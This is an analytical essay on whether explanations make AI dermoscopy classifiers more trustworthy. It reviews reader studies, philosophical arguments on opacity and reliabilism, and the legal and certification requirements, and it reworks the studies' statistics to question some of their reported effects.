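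The evidence for classifiers is also weaker than the evidence for most drugs, because most tests use stored images. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* comes closer to a drug trial. It tested a classifier called ADAE at several German centres and found that ADAE performed better than dermatologists. But ADAE only had to separate melanoma from everything else, and few patients had skin of types V or VI. The study also did not test whether ADAE's advice changed what doctors did or, as a drug trial usually would, whether patients fared better.

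### Doctors cannot always state their grounds

Experienced dermatologists don't seem to work through a list of signs either. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier eye-tracking study by Dreiseitl's group, in which 16 people examined 28 images. The experts were faster and more accurate than the novices and their eyes stopped at fewer points, which suggests that they recognised the overall pattern. In Chanda and colleagues' own eye-tracking data, more experienced dermatologists also made fewer stops, with a correlation of −0.44 between experience and number of stops when a program supplied only its diagnosis.

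When doctors do state their reasons, they often disagree. In Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, the same research group asked clinicians to justify each diagnosis by choosing signs from a list. For each pair of clinicians who had judged the same image, the researchers measured the overlap between their two sets of signs, $A$ and $B$:

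$$D = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}.$$

If two clinicians each choose two signs and have one in common, the overlap is 0.5. The average overlap across 5,165 pairs was 0.28, and the median was close to zero, so a typical pair shared almost no signs. Clinicians may disagree less than these figures suggest, because several signs on the list can fit the same harmless mole and two clinicians may pick different ones.

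A doctor may also come up with her stated reasons for a diagnosis only after making it. Anyone who rejects classifiers because their diagnoses come without an explanation would therefore have to reject much of expert dermatology too.

Dermatologists can't always explain their diagnoses either, which is a fair objection to holding programs to a higher standard than people, but the two are not equivalent. A dermatologist who can't say why a mole worries her still knows that ink on the skin is not part of the mole. She can touch the lesion, ask how long it has been there, and refuse to judge a blurry photograph. Her odd habits also affect only her own patients, while a flaw in a widely sold classifier affects every clinic that uses it.

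### Explaining one opaque program with another

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) give a more philosophical reason for relying on tests. They call an algorithm opaque if nobody could follow its calculations from input to output. The usual remedy is to add a second algorithm that describes the first. For a skin-cancer classifier, the description might relate a mole's size, shape and colour to outputs such as "melanoma" or "nevus".

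The algorithm used to explain a classifier is opaque too. A doctor who receives its heatmap or decision tree still needs a reason to believe that it represents what the classifier did. If a third algorithm supplied that reason, the same question would arise again. Durán and Jongsma therefore base trust on "computational reliabilism", the view that people can be justified in believing an algorithm's results without understanding its inner workings, if they have good outside evidence that it is reliable.

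Their argument works well against an untested heatmap but less well against explanation methods in general, because researchers can test an explanation method the same way they test a classifier, as Rahman's group did with its control classifiers. If outside evidence of reliability can justify trust in a diagnosis, it can also justify trust in an explanation. Few explanation methods for skin classifiers have passed such tests, but more experiments could fill this gap in the evidence.

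Durán and Jongsma don't think a reliable diagnosis is enough to decide what to do. As Véliz and colleagues put it, a doctor may be justified in believing that a patient has cancer without being justified in giving chemotherapy. The decision also depends on what the patient values.

For a suspicious mole, the decision is usually whether to do a biopsy. Let $p$ be the probability of melanoma, $B$ the benefit of finding a melanoma now, and $C$ the harm of a needless biopsy. A biopsy is worthwhile if $pB > (1-p)C$, which means

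$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If finding a melanoma does 49 times as much good as a needless biopsy does harm, the doctor should biopsy any lesion with a melanoma probability above 2%. This rule doesn't use image features, so an explanation matters to the decision only if it changes the probability. Suppose the classifier gives a mole a probability of 6%, and the doctor then learns that surgical ink raised the score. If the probability without the ink is 1%, she no longer has reason to do the biopsy.

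### When conditions change

A test of an algorithm's reliability holds only for the conditions in which it was run. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that correctly learns to expect more severe cancer in a district with a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed, but the algorithm still gives the district's patients more serious diagnoses. Véliz and colleagues argue that the resulting overtreatment would be hard to notice without randomised trials.

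A skin classifier's false alarms would be easier to notice than its missed melanomas. If new lamps made it flag harmless moles, pathologists would soon see a rise in benign biopsies, but if the lamps made it mistake melanomas for harmless moles, nobody might know until the patients returned with advanced disease. Some overtreatment could also go unnoticed, as Véliz and colleagues warn, because pathologists can't tell from a slide whether a small cancer would ever have threatened the patient.

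According to the 2024 Chanda study, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that thorough validation can address worries about reliability without the problems that explanations introduce. This validation would use data from both the developers' own source and elsewhere.

A classifier that misses none of $n$ melanomas in a test could still have a true miss rate as high as about $3/n$ (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), which is 3% for a test on 100 melanomas. Testing 100 melanomas for every combination of five cameras, six skin types and ten body sites would take 30,000 melanomas, far more than HAM10000 contains. No developer can test every combination, or test cameras that aren't on the market yet.

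Knowledge of the features is most valuable here. Once researchers know that a classifier responds to a pink tint, they can shift the colours of existing photographs and measure the effect without waiting for patients from a new clinic. Ghassemi seems to accept this kind of use. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on one of her talks, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems and catch their flaws. So the two sides disagree more about whether a doctor should receive an explanation with each diagnosis than about whether developers should investigate features.

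In a review of the debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical program that lacks explanations. This is reasonable if a doctor who makes the final decision can correct the program's errors, which experiments can test.

### Does a complicated network limit understanding?

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, asks what a model can teach people about the world, a separate question from whether to trust its answers. She argues that a model's complexity limits this understanding less than "link uncertainty" does, meaning a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent.

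She starts with a model of segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling used in the 1970s, which is simple enough to run with coins on a checkerboard. Each coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and the board ends up segregated. The rules are easy to understand, but the model alone shows only that mild preferences *could* segregate a city. To find out whether they do, researchers need evidence about real people's moves.

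Sullivan then compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque. One predicts diseases from medical records, one is the 2017 Stanford skin classifier, and one predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. She thinks the skin classifier can provide the most understanding, because doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to melanoma. The face classifier provides the least, because its predictions partly reflect grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, and there is little other evidence for the theory its developers wanted to support. If the three models are equally opaque, opacity can't explain why people can learn so much more from one than from another.

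The argument is persuasive about the network's individual weights, since nobody needs to read millions of numbers to learn something about melanoma. But the medical evidence links melanoma to features such as irregular borders and a blue-whitish veil, and that evidence supports the classifier only if the classifier uses those features. If the classifier responds to rulers in the images instead, its link to the disease is as weak as the face classifier's link to hormones.

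Sullivan recognises this danger and relies on saliency maps to rule out such proxies. She accepts that the maps are only approximate but considers them enough to "open the door" to understanding. For skin lesions they are not enough, because they show where in the image the network's evidence lies but not which feature it is. Her argument is therefore a strong reason to identify the features by other means. Researchers could do this by altering images, without simplifying the network.

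### Using a readable model from the start

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. People can read an interpretable model directly, whereas the explanation of a black box is a readable approximation of a model they can't read. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Boris Babic and colleagues describe such an approximation as imitating the black box's outputs, while the black box still makes the decisions. If an approximation matches a classifier's answers for 95% of lesions, then for one lesion in 20 it explains a diagnosis that the classifier did not give.

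Durán and Jongsma worry about a regress in which an algorithm used to explain a model needs explaining itself. Rudin's proposal to use models that people can read avoids this regress, since such models need no second algorithm. Durán and Jongsma reply that more transparent algorithms don't guarantee better explanations. Concept bottleneck models illustrate their point, since an opaque network still scores the signs on which the diagnosis is based.

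The other question is how much less accurate a readable model is. Chanda and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect signs of melanoma and nevus, and it diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two melanoma signs. Its balanced accuracy was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network of the same design. The researchers say this refutes the idea that interpretability reduces accuracy. However, with about 200 test images, the 95% confidence interval for the readable model ran from 75.6% to 86.3%, so the study could easily have missed a loss of a few percentage points.

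In its next study, the group found that the sign-based program didn't work well enough on new images, because it could be trained only on images that dermatologists had annotated. To improve accuracy, the researchers added a separate output that predicts the diagnosis directly and can learn from images without annotations. The new program scored 86.5% on images from the same sources as its training set and 76.9% on images from another clinic, compared with 83.6% and 77.1% for an ordinary network. But its diagnosis no longer follows from the signs it reports, so it lacks the property that Rudin wants.

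*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations are still worthwhile because they can improve doctors' practical understanding of a program, make teams of doctors and programs more accurate, and help doctors justify their decisions. The claim about accuracy is the easiest to test.

### What doctors owe their patients

Some people think doctors owe patients reasons for a diagnosis, however accurate it is. Véliz and colleagues describe a patient and a doctor who receive a black-box recommendation for chemotherapy. Neither can tell whether it is based on, for example, the assumption that the patient would accept severe pain for a longer life. If the patient can't question such assumptions, she can't give properly informed consent.

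Recommending treatment involves more of these judgements than diagnosis does. In a skin classifier, the main one is the choice of threshold. A program that flags every lesion with a melanoma probability above 2% in effect treats finding a melanoma as 49 times as important as avoiding a needless biopsy. A patient may reasonably want to know this, and the manufacturer can disclose it without identifying any image features.

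An explanation is also worth giving only if it is true. If a doctor tells a patient that the program found a blue-whitish veil when it had responded to the darkness of the photograph, the patient is worse informed than if the doctor had said, "It is usually right about moles like yours, but we don't know why."

### A study with 116 clinicians

Most explanations for skin-cancer programs are pictures. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found image-based explanations in 17 of 26 papers, and Grad-CAM was the most common kind. Chanda and colleagues report that doctors mostly ignored the explanations in an earlier large study by Tschandl's group. The 2024 program was meant to be more helpful by naming the signs it detected and outlining where they were.

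Fourteen dermatologists prepared the training material. They knew each lesion's diagnosis and marked the signs that supported it on 3,611 images from HAM10000. Training then minimised

$$L = L_{\text{signs}} + 10\,L_{\text{overlap}},$$

where the second term is high when the program's Grad-CAM highlights miss the areas that the dermatologists marked. In the tests, the program's highlights overlapped clinicians' markings better than an ordinary network's did (0.48 compared with 0.39). The researchers take the program's stronger focus on lesions as evidence that the ordinary network had learned more false associations. That doesn't follow, because they had trained one program's maps to look right and not the other's.

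The reader study had 116 clinicians complete it, nearly all of them dermatologists or dermatologists in training. Each classified 15 dermoscopic images, one of them a repeat, as melanoma or nevus. They classified the same images in three rounds, at least two weeks apart. In the first round they worked alone, in the second they received the program's diagnosis, and in the third they also received its explanation.

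| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the program | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the program was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The program's diagnosis alone clearly helped the clinicians. Adding the explanation made no significant difference to their accuracy (p = 0.34), and they were still less accurate than the program, which was right 81% of the time.

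The study's best-known results concern confidence and trust, which the clinicians rated from 1 to 10 for each image. The researchers report that explanations raised confidence by 12.25% and trust by 17.52%. But the average ratings in the paper rose by only about a quarter of a point each, from about 7.5 to 7.8 for confidence and from 6.7 to 7.0 for trust.

The difference probably arises because the researchers averaged percentage changes for individual images. If one rating rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the changes are +100% and −50%. Their average is +25%, although the average rating is still 3.

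The increases may not be due to the explanations. Every clinician received them in the last round, after judging the same images twice, and may have become more confident through practice. Half the clinicians should have received the explanations in the second round so that the researchers could separate the two effects.

More trust is useful only if doctors trust the correct diagnoses. The program displayed either "strong evidence" or only "some evidence" for a sign, but clinicians' average trust was almost identical in the two cases, at 6.95 and 6.96. They trusted a melanoma diagnosis slightly more when the program's explanation resembled the reasons they had given in the first round (a correlation of 0.23). For nevi the correlation was slightly negative, possibly because the program's explanation for "nevus" was often that the lesion was a "melanoma simulator", which many clinicians didn't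 accept.

### Help or persuasion?

The last row of the table is the most important for safety. Clinicians accepted wrong advice slightly more often when it came with an explanation, but the increase of 4.8 percentage points was not statistically significant (confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9). The study found no sign that explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice, and the results don't rule out a substantial harm.

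A little algebra shows why accuracy can't settle the matter. Let $r$ be the share of cases in which the program is right, $a$ the share of its right answers that doctors accept, and $b$ the share of its wrong answers that they accept. With only two possible diagnoses, doctors are right when they accept right advice or reject wrong advice:

$$\text{accuracy} = ra + (1-r)(1-b).$$

In the round without explanations, $r$ was 0.81 and $b$ was 0.63, and the other figures imply that $a$ was about 0.80. The formula then gives 72%, which matches the study's result.

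Suppose an explanation only persuades, as a reassuring tone of voice could, and makes doctors 5 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong. Accuracy would rise by $(0.81 - 0.19) \times 5 = 3.1$ points, although the doctors would be no better at judging when the program is wrong. If the explanation instead halved the share of wrong answers that doctors accept, accuracy would rise by about 6 points, and the doctors would be catching more of the program's errors, as a safety check requires.

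Researchers need to report $a$ and $b$ separately. They should also test misleading explanations, such as signs taken from another patient's lesion. If doctors follow the advice just as often with those, the content of the explanations isn't helping them.

### Following doctors' eyes

The 2025 study did find an improvement in accuracy. In it, 76 dermatologists judged 16 images each, first with the program's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with an explanation as well. Average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), a gain of less than half an image per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

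Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why this study found an effect when the earlier one hadn't. The program was more accurate, it offered only its most confident explanation, and the dermatologists didn't also have to rate their confidence and trust. But the round with explanations again came after the one without. The researchers cite research on radiologists to argue that doctors rarely remember medical images for long. Even if that is true of dermatologists, they could have improved through practice.

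Part of the gain could also have come from explanations making dermatologists more willing to accept the program's advice, whether or not it was right. In the 753 cases included in the eye-movement analysis, dermatologists agreed with the program 85.5% of the time without explanations and 87.4% with them. If this increase came only from greater willingness to accept any advice, and the program was as accurate on these images as on its internal test set, accuracy would have risen by about 1.4 points, half of the reported gain. Practice, chance or real help from the explanations could have produced the rest.

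The program produces its diagnosis and its list of signs as separate outputs, so the signs it lists are not necessarily the reasons for its diagnosis. If the explanations did help, they may have done so by drawing attention to part of the lesion, as a colleague might. That could be valuable in a clinic, but it reveals little about the features behind the diagnosis.

Eye movements show that dermatologists examined an image more closely when they disagreed with the program. Without explanations, their eyes stopped at an average of 19.6 points when they disagreed and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the averages rose to 22.7 and 16.7, which is unsurprising because there was more on the screen to read. When the program was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the rounds with and without explanations, so there is no evidence that a wrong explanation prompted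 dermatologists to look harder.

Both studies used only melanomas and nevi, in equal numbers, all confirmed by biopsy. In a clinic most lesions are harmless, and doctors may react differently to a program that raises many false alarms. The best test would randomly assign clinics to use the same classifier with or without explanations, and compare missed cancers and needless biopsies.

### The law and two certified products

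Chanda and colleagues write that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires users to be able to interpret all decisions based on algorithms. The German study of ADAE also states that EU standards require explainability. The regulation's text is narrower than the first claim. Its article on automated decisions covers those "based solely on automated processing", and its disclosure rules for such decisions require meaningful information about the logic involved. These rules often won't apply when a dermatologist considers a classifier's output and then makes her own decision, and even when they apply, they don't require a list of image features.

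Makers of certified products also disclose little about the products' explanations. Lenoir, Ferrera and colleagues, in *Explainable AI in Dermatology*, list ATBM Master with Moleanalyzer Pro, a system that photographs the whole body and analyses dermoscopic images. It is a class IIa device under the EU's medical device rules, the second-lowest of four risk classes. The system offers heatmaps and rule-based criteria, but Lenoir and colleagues could not find public details of how far the certification covers them. Researchers have published tests of the system's diagnoses, but there is little public information on whether its explanations are valid.

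The other example, deepLive, produces microscope-like images of living skin and gives a score for basal cell carcinoma, along with heatmaps. It is also a class IIa device, and Lenoir and colleagues report that its public documents don't specify a separate certification status for the AI outputs or explanations. A clinic that buys either system can't assume from the certificate that anyone has checked whether the heatmaps show what the program used.
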